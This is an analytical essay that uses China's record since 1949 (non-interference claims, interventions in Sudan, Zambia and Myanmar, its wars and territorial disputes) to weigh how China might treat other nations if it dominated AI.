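# What China's international conduct suggests about how it would treat other nations if it dominated AI

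## Why is China's record used to predict what it would do with superior AI?

Mao Zedong proclaimed the People's Republic of China (PRC) in October 1949, when his Communists had nearly won a civil war. The defeated Nationalist government withdrew to the island of Taiwan that December. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has ruled the PRC since its founding and controls both its government and its army, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PRC was poor and often isolated for its first thirty years. Market reforms that began in 1978 made it the world's second-largest economy, and under Xi Jinping, the party's leader since 2012, it has become the main rival of the United States in artificial intelligence.

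Outsiders have argued for decades about what China would do with more power. They now also argue about an extreme case, AI superiority, which means a lead in AI large enough to give one state a lasting military, economic and intelligence advantage over all others. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Two days later, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

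No state has ever held AI superiority, so there is no precedent for how one would use it. People instead infer what China would do from more than seventy-five years of its conduct. They reason that a state's past actions show its aims and methods, and that it held back from much else because acting would have brought retaliation, hurt trade, or required more loyal enforcers than it could find. AI superiority would remove many of those constraints. On this view, China would pursue the same aims by the same methods, with less to stop it, and other nations would fare accordingly.

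It is hard to tell how much of China's conduct reflects its aims and how much reflects its circumstances. A government that leaves its neighbour alone because it has no wish to rule it will probably go on doing so as it grows stronger, but one that holds off because the neighbour has a nuclear-armed ally may not. The two look the same from outside, and some writers hold that China deliberately conceals its aims while it is weak. A point raised less often is that some harsh conduct comes from fear, and a state that nobody could threaten might have less reason for it.

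### What Beijing says it will not trade away

An obvious source for China's aims is the list of "core interests" that Beijing publishes and says it will not compromise on. *Securing China's core interests* (Zeng, Xiao and Breslin, 2015) starts from a 2011 government White Paper whose list includes sovereignty, national security, territorial integrity, "national reunification" (Taiwan), the political system and social stability, and the conditions for continued economic development. In 2013 Xi added that no country should expect China to bargain over these interests.

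Read literally, this list is defensive. It includes CCP rule and territory that Beijing already regards as Chinese, and nothing in it requires governing anybody else. But Zeng and his co-authors read 108 Chinese academic articles on the subject from 2008 to 2013 and found no settled account of where core interests end. Agencies have a reason to stretch the term, since a "core" interest attracts money and influence. People in the forestry sector had even claimed it for a tree-planting programme. Vagueness also helps the leadership keep its options open abroad and avoid looking weak at home. This makes prediction harder, because the list could grow as China gains more power to enforce it.

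International relations scholars call a state a status quo power if it is broadly content with existing borders and rules, and a revisionist power if it seeks to change them in its favour. China is hard to classify because a state can be revisionist about one island and content with most other borders. The articles in the sample do suggest some shift towards revisionism. Earlier Chinese writing on the "China threat" focused on how China could reassure others, whereas Zeng and colleagues found authors who wanted the rest of the world to adapt to China. About a quarter of the articles also described the United States as "containing" China. If China's leaders share that belief, some of their conduct may be a response to pressure that AI superiority would remove.

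### How Anthropic uses the record

In May 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, published its own case for keeping China behind, a policy paper aimed at Washington called *2028*. The paper describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chip exports and stopped Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones. American AI is then 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for its use. In the other, the United States does neither, Chinese models stay close to the best, and China makes up the remaining difference by adopting them faster in its economy and army.

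Anthropic's evidence about the CCP comes from how the party already uses AI, including to censor speech and hack foreign governments and companies. In Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to the Uyghurs, security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring on a scale that human police could not have managed alone. China also exports such tools to other autocracies. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers, and that powerful AI may end that dependence.

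This is rather narrow evidence about foreign policy. Xinjiang shows what the CCP does to people it already governs. The hacking does reach into other countries, but most large states spy. The case doesn't include wars, border settlements, trade punishments or the status of Taiwan. The bad scenario is also milder than Anthropic's introduction suggests. The introduction mentions China "even overtaking America", but in the scenario Chinese models are still a few months behind. China gains access to critical infrastructure in most countries, and influence over markets that run on cheap Huawei and Alibaba data centres. That would be serious, but it falls far short of ruling other countries.

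In China's state-run press, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) was dismissive and complained that Anthropic should have argued for dialogue. American critics have pointed to commercial motives. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies invoked China to win defence contracts and fend off regulation. Such motives don't make the premise false, but it is influential in American politics, and people draw opposite conclusions from it. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei again asked for tighter export controls in November 2026, arguing that a secure lead gives companies room to be careful, while President Trump has cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules.

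Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects to the choice itself. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, he calls it a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking root around the world. People once expected the internet to spread democracy, and he thinks Anthropic is repeating their mistake in the opposite direction by assuming that a technology carries its makers' politics. The two national camps are also less separate than the scenarios require. Perplexity, an American AI company, lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Ding does not describe the missing scenarios, which weakens his objection a little, but it is easy to imagine one in which most countries mix American and Chinese systems and keep their own political habits.

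### Three fears that travel together

Some of this disagreement comes from people having different dangers in mind. The writer Arjun Panickssery distinguishes three fears that he thinks American executives and politicians shift between when they talk about winning the race. The first is overthrow, in which China brings down other governments, perhaps on the way to dominating the world. The second is imitation, in which China becomes richer and more admired without any aggression, and other countries copy its system as many once copied America's. The third is entrenchment, in which China only fortifies its own regime until nobody can remove it.

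Overthrow, imitation and entrenchment each call for different evidence. The evidence on overthrow is China's use of force since 1949, its pressure on Taiwan and in the South China Sea, and its covert activity inside other countries. For imitation, it is China's lending, technology sales and conduct in the United Nations, which can show whether Beijing pushes its system on others or deals with any willing partner. Entrenchment concerns rule at home, so the evidence comes from Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong, and Anthropic's argument about human enforcers applies mostly to this case. China's record in those three places cannot show that the CCP wants to govern foreigners, but it is still relevant to overthrow because the CCP's treatment of people who resist its rule suggests what a conquered nation might expect.

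Panickssery himself thinks the fear of overthrow is unfounded, mainly because China has fought close to home and has little history of backing coups abroad. He sets Taiwan aside as a special case, though many people in Taiwan would not. He also raises a fair objection to his own view, which is that a European in 1895 might have been equally reassuring about the United States, which then had a small army and seldom acted outside its own continent.

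His list omits an outcome that resembles quite a lot of China's actual behaviour. A dominant China might leave every foreign government in place and punish those that cross its red lines, the acts (such as official dealings with Taiwan) that Beijing says it will not tolerate. One method is economic coercion, which means cutting or threatening trade, investment, travel or supplies to change another state's policy. No government falls and nobody copies anything, but the target country loses some of its freedom to decide. This outcome requires less extrapolation than the other three, because China would only have to do more of something it already does.

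### What a lead would change

The threat of retaliation is the main constraint on war between great powers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists capabilities that forecasters think could weaken this constraint, including coordinated drone swarms, automated industry that multiplies arms production, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to strike back, and missile defences good enough to undermine mutual assured destruction, in which any nuclear attacker can expect to be destroyed in return.

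In cyber operations the change could come sooner. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model can find software flaws and chain them together without human help, and the company argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP would have been the first to use it. Ding thinks this claim has some validity, because Chinese rules might require a laboratory to report software flaws to the government. But he finds the rules ambiguous and doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

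Anthropic does not develop how surveillance without human enforcers could help a state rule other countries. An occupying power needs police, informers and clerks who will side with it against their own neighbours, and the shortage of such people has always made foreign rule difficult. If software did most of the watching, holding a conquered country would become easier, and a state might begin to want conquests it had never thought worth the trouble. Beijing could also threaten to withhold AI from countries whose ministries and firms ran on Chinese systems, while a China that needed foreign suppliers and customers less would lose less by offending them.

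How far any of this applies depends on the size of the AI lead, which people seldom specify. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei which capabilities he means, how large the lead would be and how long it would last. Bauschard also asks how a marginal advantage in one model would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics still matter.

The most extreme form of AI dominance is a decisive strategic advantage, in which one state can impose its will and no other can resist. As Amadori and colleagues explain, forecasters who expect this outcome argue that once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the leader will also improve faster, so even a small gap will widen until nobody can close it. The leader would then use its AI for weapons research and eventually be able to disarm its rivals with little damage to itself and shut down their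 AI programmes by threat or force. Other forecasters agree that AI will take over much human work but do not expect it to produce a weapon that lets one state prevail over all the others.

How well China's record predicts its behaviour depends a good deal on the size of its lead. If China had the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants for America, its rivals would probably still have their nuclear weapons, allies and markets, and Anthropic says the competition has no finish line. Most of the old constraints would remain, so China's past behaviour, including its restraint, would be a reasonable guide. If China had a decisive advantage, its past restraint would be reassuring only where it came from a lack of desire to act rather than from those constraints.

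Which case is more likely depends partly on how quickly a country can put new AI to use. Anthropic says that a regime can field a new military AI capability "in weeks, not years". Ding's historical work on more than ten general-purpose technologies suggests that adoption is slower. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons. Ding also argues in ChinAI that China is worse than the United States at spreading technology through its economy, noting that its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate even though it has giant cloud-computing companies. If he is right, rivals would have years to respond to a Chinese lead.

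Ding's case is good for armies and economies but seems weaker for software. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, using Mythos Preview, fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. AI helped defenders there, but attackers would not have to wait decades to benefit either. Ding accepts that self-improving AI might break the historical pattern. He argues that it would still meet friction, but on weak evidence from an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers, for a time, spent their Fridays cleaning up AI-written code.

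Beijing appears to be planning for a gradual AI transition. Transformer notes that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention human-level or superhuman AI, that its economic planners compare AI to steam engines and electricity, and that the state has made no concerted move to pool computing power for a single large project. This is some evidence that China is not seeking a decisive advantage, but little evidence of what it would do if it gained one anyway.

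### What to ask of each episode

A list of China's actions alone is of little use for predicting what it would do with superior AI, because the prediction depends heavily on whether China was unwilling or unable to do more. For each episode, we also need to ask what China wanted, what means it used, and what held it back.

China's official statements give some evidence of what it wants, but "core interests" is an elastic term, which limits what they can show. Settlements are often better evidence, particularly where China could have taken more than it did. China's methods deserve separate attention because states tend to keep using methods they know. A state practised in economic coercion, or in gray-zone action (pressure that changes the situation on land or at sea but stays below the level that would bring war), would probably use new AI for those purposes before it tried anything unfamiliar.

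Why China held back is the hardest thing to establish, and Chinese observers themselves disagree about it. One article in the sample that Zeng and his co-authors studied reports a complaint that the government, which had used force in territorial disputes before the reform era, had lately lacked the courage to do so. Someone else could describe the same caution as prudence or contentment. The most useful episodes are those in which a constraint weakened while the dispute was still open, because they show what China did next.

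## Does China follow its own rule of non-interference?

Beijing usually responds to fears about its growing power by saying that China does not interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It made this commitment in the *Agreement between the Republic of India and the People's Republic of China* (1954), a treaty about trade and pilgrimage. The preamble lists mutual respect for territorial integrity and sovereignty, mutual non-aggression, mutual non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. Chinese diplomats still cite these as the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs credits them to Zhou Enlai, the PRC's first premier, who proposed them in the negotiations with India.

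The rest of the agreement concerns Tibet, which the PLA had entered in 1950. It lists the towns where traders could hold markets and the mountain passes they could cross, and it refers throughout to the "Tibet Region of China". So India accepted that Tibet was Chinese in the same document in which it promised to stay out of China's internal affairs, which made non-interference useful to Beijing from the start. The agreement lapsed in 1962 after eight years, a few months before the two countries went to war.

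The answer depends largely on what counts as an internal affair. Beijing includes CCP rule, Tibet, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and can also include what foreigners say about them in their own countries. In August 2006 Michael Sata, an opposition candidate for president of Zambia, told a rally that Taiwan was a sovereign state. A counsellor at the Chinese embassy replied that the statement "seriously interfered" with China's internal affairs, according to China Daily's *China condemns Zambian opposition leader's statement on Taiwan* (2006). Under this definition, a candidate's remarks to voters in his own country can count as interference in China's affairs, so a Chinese diplomat who rebukes him during the election is defending the rule of non-interference.

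### Exporting revolution, and giving it up

Mao's government endorsed the Five Principles and then supported insurgents against several of its neighbours. The best-documented case is Burma, now Myanmar. Zhou visited it nine times in the 1950s and early 1960s, and the two governments called their relationship fraternal. After deadly anti-Chinese riots in Yangon in 1967, Beijing began openly backing the Communist Party of Burma. By 1973 the party's forces held most of the borderland in Shan State, in the north-east, according to *Scam Centres and Ceasefires* (2024), a briefing by the conflict research organisation Crisis Group. The Swedish research institute ISDP (2026) says Beijing backed the party to gain leverage. Defeated Chinese Nationalist troops had earlier raided China from Burmese soil, and the insurgency kept Burma's government busy at home.

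China gave the Malayan Communist Party a base for its radio station and was the main foreign backer of the Khmer Rouge, whose rule over Cambodia from 1975 to 1979 killed well over a million people. China also helped communist rebels in Thailand and guerrilla movements in Africa.

Deng Xiaoping, who became China's dominant leader in 1978, wanted foreign trade and investment. He also wanted South-East Asian governments on his side against Vietnam, which was allied with the Soviet Union. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister, told him that year that those governments would not trust China while it hosted revolutionary broadcasts aimed at them. The Malayan station closed in 1981. But China withdrew its support for foreign communist movements slowly and selectively. It went on arming the Khmer Rouge through the 1980s, against the government that Vietnam had installed in Cambodia. It dropped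 the Burmese communists only after 1988, when a new military regime, isolated by the West, began buying Chinese arms.

This history is somewhat reassuring, because China's wish to spread revolution has faded and more power would not obviously revive it. Its reasons for no longer trying to spread revolution are less reassuring. Deng needed trade and friendly relations with other countries, and a China with AI superiority might need both less.

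### Oil in the two Sudans

The state-owned China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC) signed an oil deal with Sudan in 1997, when war and American sanctions were keeping most competitors away. Crisis Group's *China’s Foreign Policy Experiment in South Sudan* (2017) traces how the investment drew Beijing into Sudanese politics. In 2003 Sudan's government began a brutal campaign against rebels in the western region of Darfur. China was buying 60 per cent of Sudan's crude oil and became its largest arms supplier, and activists called for a boycott of the 2008 Beijing Olympics. In 2007 Beijing persuaded President Omar al-Bashir to admit UN peacekeepers, partly by hinting that it might stop supporting him at the UN if he refused. Chinese diplomats also helped arrange for the peacekeepers to come from developing countries, because Bashir feared that Western troops would overthrow him.

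South Sudan became independent in 2011 with most of Sudan's oil, and fell into civil war in December 2013. China had usually responded to such wars by leaving. It carried out ten large evacuations between 2006 and 2011. The biggest was from Libya, where the war damaged projects worth more than $18.8 billion that China had left behind. In South Sudan it evacuated many of its citizens but stayed involved. Hruby's *China Used to Stay Out of Other Nations' Politics but Not Here* notes that CNPC, China's state oil company, held 40 per cent of the main oil venture. Oil paid for nearly all of South Sudan's government budget. Beijing gave financial and other support to both the government and the rebels on condition that the oil installations stayed safe. It also held back loans, and in January 2015 it brought the warring parties together in Sudan's capital.

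It used the UN for the same purpose. According to *Testing the Limits*, a study of China's role in the war, Chinese negotiators overcame some resistance to have the UN mission protect civilians at oil installations, and Beijing then decided to send a battalion of 700 soldiers. The Diplomat (2014) reported that China's ambassador spoke openly of "huge interests", while the Foreign Ministry insisted that China's principles had not changed. In 2016 the ambassador formally complained about South Sudan's finance minister, who had called Chinese oil production exploitative. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Foreign Policy in South Sudan* mentions unconfirmed rumours that Chinese representatives wanted him to resign.

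Even so, China's involvement had limits. Beijing worked through regional mediation led by African governments, and it did not try to remove the president. It disliked sanctions, but in 2015 it agreed not to block American-backed sanctions on some commanders after Washington took more senior officials off the list. In Crisis Group's interpretation, China will usually help to arrange talks without dictating the result, except where its own citizens or investments are at risk.

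### A threat during Zambia's election

Sata made his 2006 remark about Taiwan as part of a campaign against Chinese business, in which he called foreign traders "infestors" and promised to expel them. Local media reported that he had met Taiwanese businessmen to ask for campaign money, though he denied receiving any, according to Jamestown Foundation's *China and Zambia*. About three weeks before the vote, the Chinese ambassador, Li Baodong, said that China would have "nothing to do with Zambia" if Sata won and recognised Taiwan (China Daily, *China to sever ties with Zambia if pro-Taiwan leader wins election*, 2006). Zambian newspapers reported that Li had also put Chinese investments on hold until after the election, which China denied (Salon, *Stupid Chinese imperialist bullying*, 2006).

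Li was describing a known policy, since China cuts ties with any government that recognises Taiwan. But he described it to voters during a campaign, and the Carnegie Endowment (2006) called such direct involvement very unusual for diplomats from any country. Sata lost that election but won the presidency in 2011, on his fourth attempt according to The World's *Zambian election results check Chinese influence in Africa* (2011). He did not recognise Taiwan, and China kept its ties with Zambia. Beijing seems to have cared about Zambia's Taiwan policy and been willing to work with a president it had campaigned against.

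### Both sides of Myanmar's war

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi in February 2021. Beijing had worked hard to build relations with her and was unhappy about the coup. For years it declined to treat the coup leader, Min Aung Hlaing, as head of state, and in December 2022 it let the UN Security Council pass its first resolution on Myanmar.

Beijing also had old contacts among the enemies of Myanmar's army. When the Burmese communists collapsed in 1989, their fighters from ethnic minorities formed separate armed groups along the Chinese border. China pushed these groups to keep ceasefires with the army, but also armed them, directly or indirectly, so that the army would hesitate to attack. One of these groups is the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA), whose members are mostly Mandarin-speaking Kokang people.

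In October 2023 the MNDAA and two allies launched a large offensive. Crisis Group believes that Beijing tacitly supported it because the junta had failed to close border compounds from which criminals defrauded Chinese citizens online. The Diplomat (2023) published the opposite view, that China would not risk its trade by interfering. The fighting had cut the main roads to the border, and drone strikes had destroyed about 120 cargo trucks. That is a fair objection, but Beijing may have expected a shorter campaign. Tan (2025), in *China says it doesn't interfere. The war next door suggests otherwise*, reports that analysts initially speculated that China had approved the offensive, and quotes one who says that Beijing never imagined the army would lose Lashio.

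The MNDAA took Lashio, a trading city and the Myanmar army's north-eastern headquarters, in August 2024. China then turned against the group. It closed border crossings and restricted fuel, food and medicine, and it held the group's leader inside China, allegedly to pressure the MNDAA, while claiming that he was having medical treatment (Myanmar Now, *Kokang army to withdraw from Lashio under Chinese-brokered ceasefire with Myanmar junta*). The MNDAA signed a ceasefire in January 2025. In April, Chinese monitors watched the Myanmar army take back the city (RFA, *China monitors ceasefire as Myanmar rebel army hands northern city back*, 2025).

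China's defence is that both sides invited the monitors, according to a Foreign Ministry spokesman quoted in the party-run newspaper Global Times. The Special Advisory Council for Myanmar's *China’s Intervention Behind the Junta’s Shameful Reoccupation of Lashio From the MNDAA* (2025) dismisses this, arguing that Beijing put its own interests first despite its talk of non-interference. The MNDAA's invitation does not count for much, because China was holding the group's leader. The army's consent was presumably real, since it was getting a city back.

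China has since put similar pressure on other armed groups. Fulcrum's *How China Outmanoeuvres the West in Myanmar* describes a "five-cut policy" of withholding internet, fuel, electricity, food and other essential goods from such groups until they submit. The United Wa State Army, the strongest group on the border, announced it would stop supplying other rebels because China was threatening to punish it, and its deputy leader spoke of the worst crisis in 40 years. Another group from the 2023 offensive agreed to a truce in October 2025.

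With these allies gone, the pro-democracy forces lost ground. China backed elections that outside monitors widely derided, and the new parliament made Min Aung Hlaing president in April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar’s pro-democracy revolution weakens five years on*. Xi gave him a state welcome in June, according to CNA's *China, Myanmar pursue deeper ties as leaders hold talks in Beijing* (2026).

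Beijing still deals with both sides in Myanmar. Liu Yun, a Chinese researcher interviewed in *Backs Naypyidaw, But Wants Results* (Choudhury, 2026), says Beijing's priority is to have good enough relations with every force that will matter, rather than to pick a winner. In late 2026 China lifted most fuel restrictions on MNDAA areas but kept tighter controls on groups that had cooperated less.

### Is the rule sincere, a shield or a convenience?

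Some people see non-interference as a sincere norm with exceptions. Others see it as a way to protect the CCP and friendly governments from outside criticism. Still others think China follows the rule where its interests are small and drops it as they grow.

If China sincerely holds the norm, it should keep to it even when doing so hurts its interests, and sometimes it has. It accepted its losses in Libya. In 2011 Myanmar suspended China's largest project there, a dam, without warning and turned towards the West. Beijing was alarmed, but it waited and courted Aung San Suu Kyi, then in opposition, and relations recovered after she took power. But such patience is hard to distinguish from weakness. Liu Guijin, China's former envoy for African affairs, told Crisis Group that China used to withdraw from foreign crises because "interference has to be backed up with capability", and it had lacked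 the means to project enough power. China's handling of Lashio is also hard to call an exception, because China had been arming groups on that border for decades.

The shield theory explains why the doctrine is popular with embattled rulers. ABC Color's *Birmania defiende en un evento militar en Pekín la no injerencia* (2026) reported that a general from Myanmar praised sovereignty at a Chinese military forum in September 2026 and condemned sanctions and political conditions on aid. China had earlier used the threat of its UN veto to protect Myanmar from stronger action over the army's expulsion of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. But the doctrine reliably protects only China's own government, not friendly ones. In 2005 China abstained on the UN vote that sent the Darfur case to the International Criminal Court, which later ordered Bashir's arrest, and in 2023 it apparently let rebels inflict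 heavy losses on Myanmar's army.

Chinese leaders' priorities at the time explain China's interference better than economic interests alone. Those priorities once centred on revolution, and now include Taiwan, border security and investments. Growing interests explain most of what happened in South Sudan and Myanmar. Melbourne Asia Review's *China’s mediation in Myanmar* makes this case, describing a shift from non-interference to managing conflicts for the sake of national interests. But economic interests don't explain why China interfered most in the Mao years, when it had hardly any investments abroad, and the wish for trade helped to end its support for revolutions. Economic interests also don't explain the threat in Zambia, which was about Taiwan.

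On that version, a stronger China would interfere more, since it would have interests in more places and more ways to protect them. Northern Myanmar may be the closest preview, because the armed groups there depend on China for fuel, electricity and trade and can do little to hurt it. China has used this power to decide who may fight and who holds a particular city, but it has not annexed the area or tried to run it. ISEAS's *Managing the Margins* (2026) describes the approach as managing risk, with little regard for ideology and no attempt to turn the groups into proxies. That may not reassure the people who live there, since Crisis Group's *Fractured Heartland* (2025) concludes that China's brokering has reduced the fighting but entrenched divisions that could cause more of it.

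Armed groups that depend on China have not fully obeyed it either. The Kachin Independence Army, another group on the border, has kept fighting. It has bargaining power because it controls mines that supply China with rare earths, which are metals used in electronics. That power would weaken if China found another source.

### Few bases and one treaty

The best evidence that China follows its own rule is how few military bases and defence commitments it has abroad. It opened its first overseas base, in Djibouti in East Africa, only in 2017, and Crisis Group's *To Intervene or Not?* (2017) took the plans to expand it as a sign that China was no longer a passive observer. Chinese forces also use a joint logistics and training centre that opened in 2025 at Ream, a Cambodian naval base, though both governments deny that it is a Chinese base. China's only mutual defence treaty is the one it signed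 with North Korea in 1961. By comparison, the United States has more than 700 bases abroad and has promised to defend dozens of countries.

China also has little record of overthrowing governments since the 1970s. Its clearest attempt, arming the Khmer Rouge in the 1980s, failed. Over a longer period, the United States helped overthrow governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and invaded Iraq in 2003. The Soviet Union sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and more obedient leaders replaced the reformers in both countries. Russia tried to take Kyiv in 2022, and France has repeatedly used troops to save or remove rulers in its former African colonies. Leaving aside its covert efforts to influence politics in democracies, China has interfered much less than these powers in who governs other countries.

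Some of that difference probably comes from what China is able to do, as Liu Guijin's remark suggests. Bases and allies are also a poor measure of what China can do close to home. It had neither in Myanmar, but it got an army to leave Lashio by closing border gates and detaining one man.

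## How often has China used force since 1949?

China has also used its own troops to fight neighbours and the United States. It fought its largest wars in the PRC's first thirty years, when it was much weaker than it is now. The death tolls below are approximate, because governments often hid their own losses or inflated the enemy's.

| Place and date | Opponent | China's main aim | Deaths | Result |
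|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibet, 1950 | Tibetan army | Bring Tibet under PRC rule | Uncertain | Tibetan delegates accepted Chinese sovereignty in 1951 |
| Korea, 1950–53 | American, South Korean and other UN forces | Save North Korea and keep American troops off the border | Nearly 200,000 Chinese by Beijing's count; some estimates are far higher | Stalemate; North Korea survived |
| Taiwan Strait, 1954–55 and 1958 | Nationalist forces with American backing | Weaken American support for Taiwan; take coastal islands | Hundreds on each side in both crises | China gained some small islands; Taiwan gained an American defence treaty |
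| India, 1962 | India | Stop Indian advances on the disputed border | About 1,400 Indian and 700 Chinese | Chinese victory, then withdrawal from most captured land |
| Soviet border, 1969 | Soviet Union | Resist Soviet pressure on the border | About 60 Soviet; Chinese toll disputed | Tense border until settlements from 1991 |
| Paracel Islands, 1974 | South Vietnam | Control the whole island group | 18 Chinese and over 50 South Vietnamese | China has held the islands since |
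| Vietnam, 1979 | Vietnam | Punish Vietnam for invading Cambodia; deter its Soviet ally | Tens of thousands in total | Withdrawal after a month; Vietnam stayed in Cambodia for ten years |
| Johnson South Reef, 1988 | Vietnam | Gain a foothold in the Spratly Islands | 64 Vietnamese | China took six reefs |
| Taiwan Strait, 1995–96 | Taiwan | Deter moves towards independence | None | Taiwan re-elected the president China opposed |
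| Galwan Valley, 2020 | India | Disputed; probably to strengthen its border position | 20 Indian and 4 Chinese by official counts | Long stand-off; troops pulled back in stages until 2024 |

China also fought on a smaller scale. At Nathu La, a Himalayan pass, 32 Chinese and 65 Indian soldiers died in three days of fighting in 1967. China sent anti-aircraft and engineering troops to North Vietnam in the 1960s, where American aircraft bombed them.

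Force often failed to get China what it wanted. In September 1954 it began shelling Jinmen, a Nationalist-held island just off the mainland, hoping to stop Taiwan and the United States from signing a defence treaty. They signed one that December. China's missile tests of 1995–96 were meant to damage Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, but they won him votes, as Chinese analysts privately admitted afterwards.

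### Four decades without war

Chinese officials often say that their country has not fought a war in more than forty years, counting from March 1979, when the PLA left Vietnam. *China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992* (Johnston 1998) describes an older version of the argument, that the PRC has never occupied "one inch" of another country and invades only to "teach it a lesson" after some aggression.

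The claim that China has been at peace since 1979 uses too early a starting date. Chinese troops assaulted Vietnamese-held hilltops in 1980, 1981 and 1984, and fighting on that border continued for most of the decade. Political scientists commonly call a conflict a war once it has killed 1,000 combatants, and the border fighting probably passed that mark. The claim also omits the naval clash at Johnson South Reef in 1988 and the battle at Galwan, where soldiers bound by an agreement not to use guns killed each other with clubs and stones.

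China has not invaded another country since 1979, and since 1988 none of its clashes with another state has killed more than a few dozen people. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all fought much deadlier wars in those years. These were also the decades when China's economy and armed forces grew fastest, which counts against the view that a state becomes more violent simply because it becomes stronger.

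### Fewer clashes, more pressure

Between 1949 and the end of the 1980s, China got into militarised disputes more often than any other major power except the United States. Johnston made this comparison using a database of just over 2,000 disputes between 1816 and 1992. Jones, Bremer and Singer (1996), who describe the database, define a militarised dispute as one state explicitly threatening, displaying or using military force against another state's government, forces, property or territory.

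Johnston warns against reading this as a ranking of aggression, because the count includes disputes that other states started. But he also measured how violent the disputes became by multiplying a five-point scale of hostility by a 21-point scale of actions, so that a threat to impose a blockade scored 4 and all-out war scored 105. China's average was higher than the norm by a margin unlikely to be due to chance, and the American average was lower. China's rate of new disputes fell to 0.3 a year in the early 1990s, the lowest of any major power, though Johnston thought the period too short to show a trend.

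Later evidence suggests that China changed its methods more than its demands. Zhang (2019) studied coercion in the South China Sea, meaning threats or harm intended to make another state change its behaviour. China used military coercion there in the 1990s and no coercion from 2000 to 2006. When it resumed in 2007, it relied mostly on non-military means, even though its forces had improved greatly. Zhang's wider dataset has 67 cases of Chinese coercion between 1990 and 2020. Only nine were military, although about half of the cases in the 1990s were. Since then, China has used military coercion mainly on the Indian border and around Taiwan.

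Zhang's explanation is that China coerces one state partly to convince others that it is resolute, but worries about losing markets and supplies, driving its neighbours into alliances, and starting a clash that brings in another great power. Trade sanctions and coast guard ships let it look resolute at less risk. If Zhang is right, China's preference for milder methods depends on constraints that AI superiority could weaken. If China no longer feared hostile alliances, it might use its navy more readily, or milder pressure might work so well that it seldom needed the navy.

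The dataset covers only China's responses to acts it regarded as threats, such as a foreign leader meeting the Dalai Lama. It therefore cannot show how often China might take something merely because it could.

### When China fights over land

China used force in six of its 23 disputes over land and islands between 1949 and 2005, according to Fravel's *Power Shifts and Escalation* (2008). The six were its disputes with India and the Soviet Union, its land border dispute with Vietnam, and its disputes over Taiwan and two island groups in the South China Sea, the Paracels and the Spratlys. Fravel compared all 23 disputes, including those that stayed peaceful. Studies that leave out the peaceful ones cannot explain when China chooses to fight. Johnston makes this criticism of Gerald Segal, who examined nine Chinese uses of force and found no obvious pattern.

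Fravel counted 16 uses of force in those six disputes. He left out small clashes between patrols unless China seized land. He estimated that the land China gained by force was less than 3 per cent of all the territory it had disputed.

Fravel's explanation is based on a state's bargaining power in each dispute, which depends on how much of the contested land it holds and how well it can project military force over the rest. A state whose position is stable can wait for a good settlement. A state whose position is weakening expects a worse deal later, so fighting now may look better than doing nothing. It may seize land, or attack just to show that it will resist. Fravel found that such declines explain most of China's uses of force over territory.

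China went to war with India in 1962, when its leaders thought that outsiders were exploiting its weakness. China was recovering from famine, facing unrest in Xinjiang and expecting a Nationalist attack from Taiwan. Since late 1961, India had set up 36 new posts along the western part of the disputed border, some of them behind Chinese positions, and 34 in the east. A Chinese diplomat later recalled Mao's view that an offensive would "create ten years of stability on the border". China withdrew after winning the war.

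On the Taiwan front, by contrast, no fighting broke out that summer. China had moved five divisions to the coast, but American diplomats assured it that Washington would not support a Nationalist invasion. Fravel finds something similar in 1999 and 2002, when Taiwan's presidents made statements that sounded like declarations of independence. Washington publicly distanced itself from them, and Beijing responded only with angry words.

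Other cases fit this pattern. The Soviet Union had doubled its infantry divisions near the border before the Chinese ambush of 1969. Before China seized the rest of the Paracels, other governments were occupying islands in the Spratlys and looking for oil. By 1988 China still held nothing in the Spratlys, while its rivals had taken 15 more reefs and islands there since 1980. The pattern also seems to hold after the period Fravel first studied. In *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands* (2016), he argues that China stepped up pressure over these Japanese-held islands after Japan detained a Chinese fishing vessel in 2010 and bought three of the islands in 2012.

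China's neighbours may find this less comforting than it sounds, because China can feel that its position is weakening when another country responds to its expansion. India set up its new posts partly because Indian intelligence had counted as many as 21 new Chinese posts controlling another 4,600 square kilometres, and both governments thought they were defending themselves.

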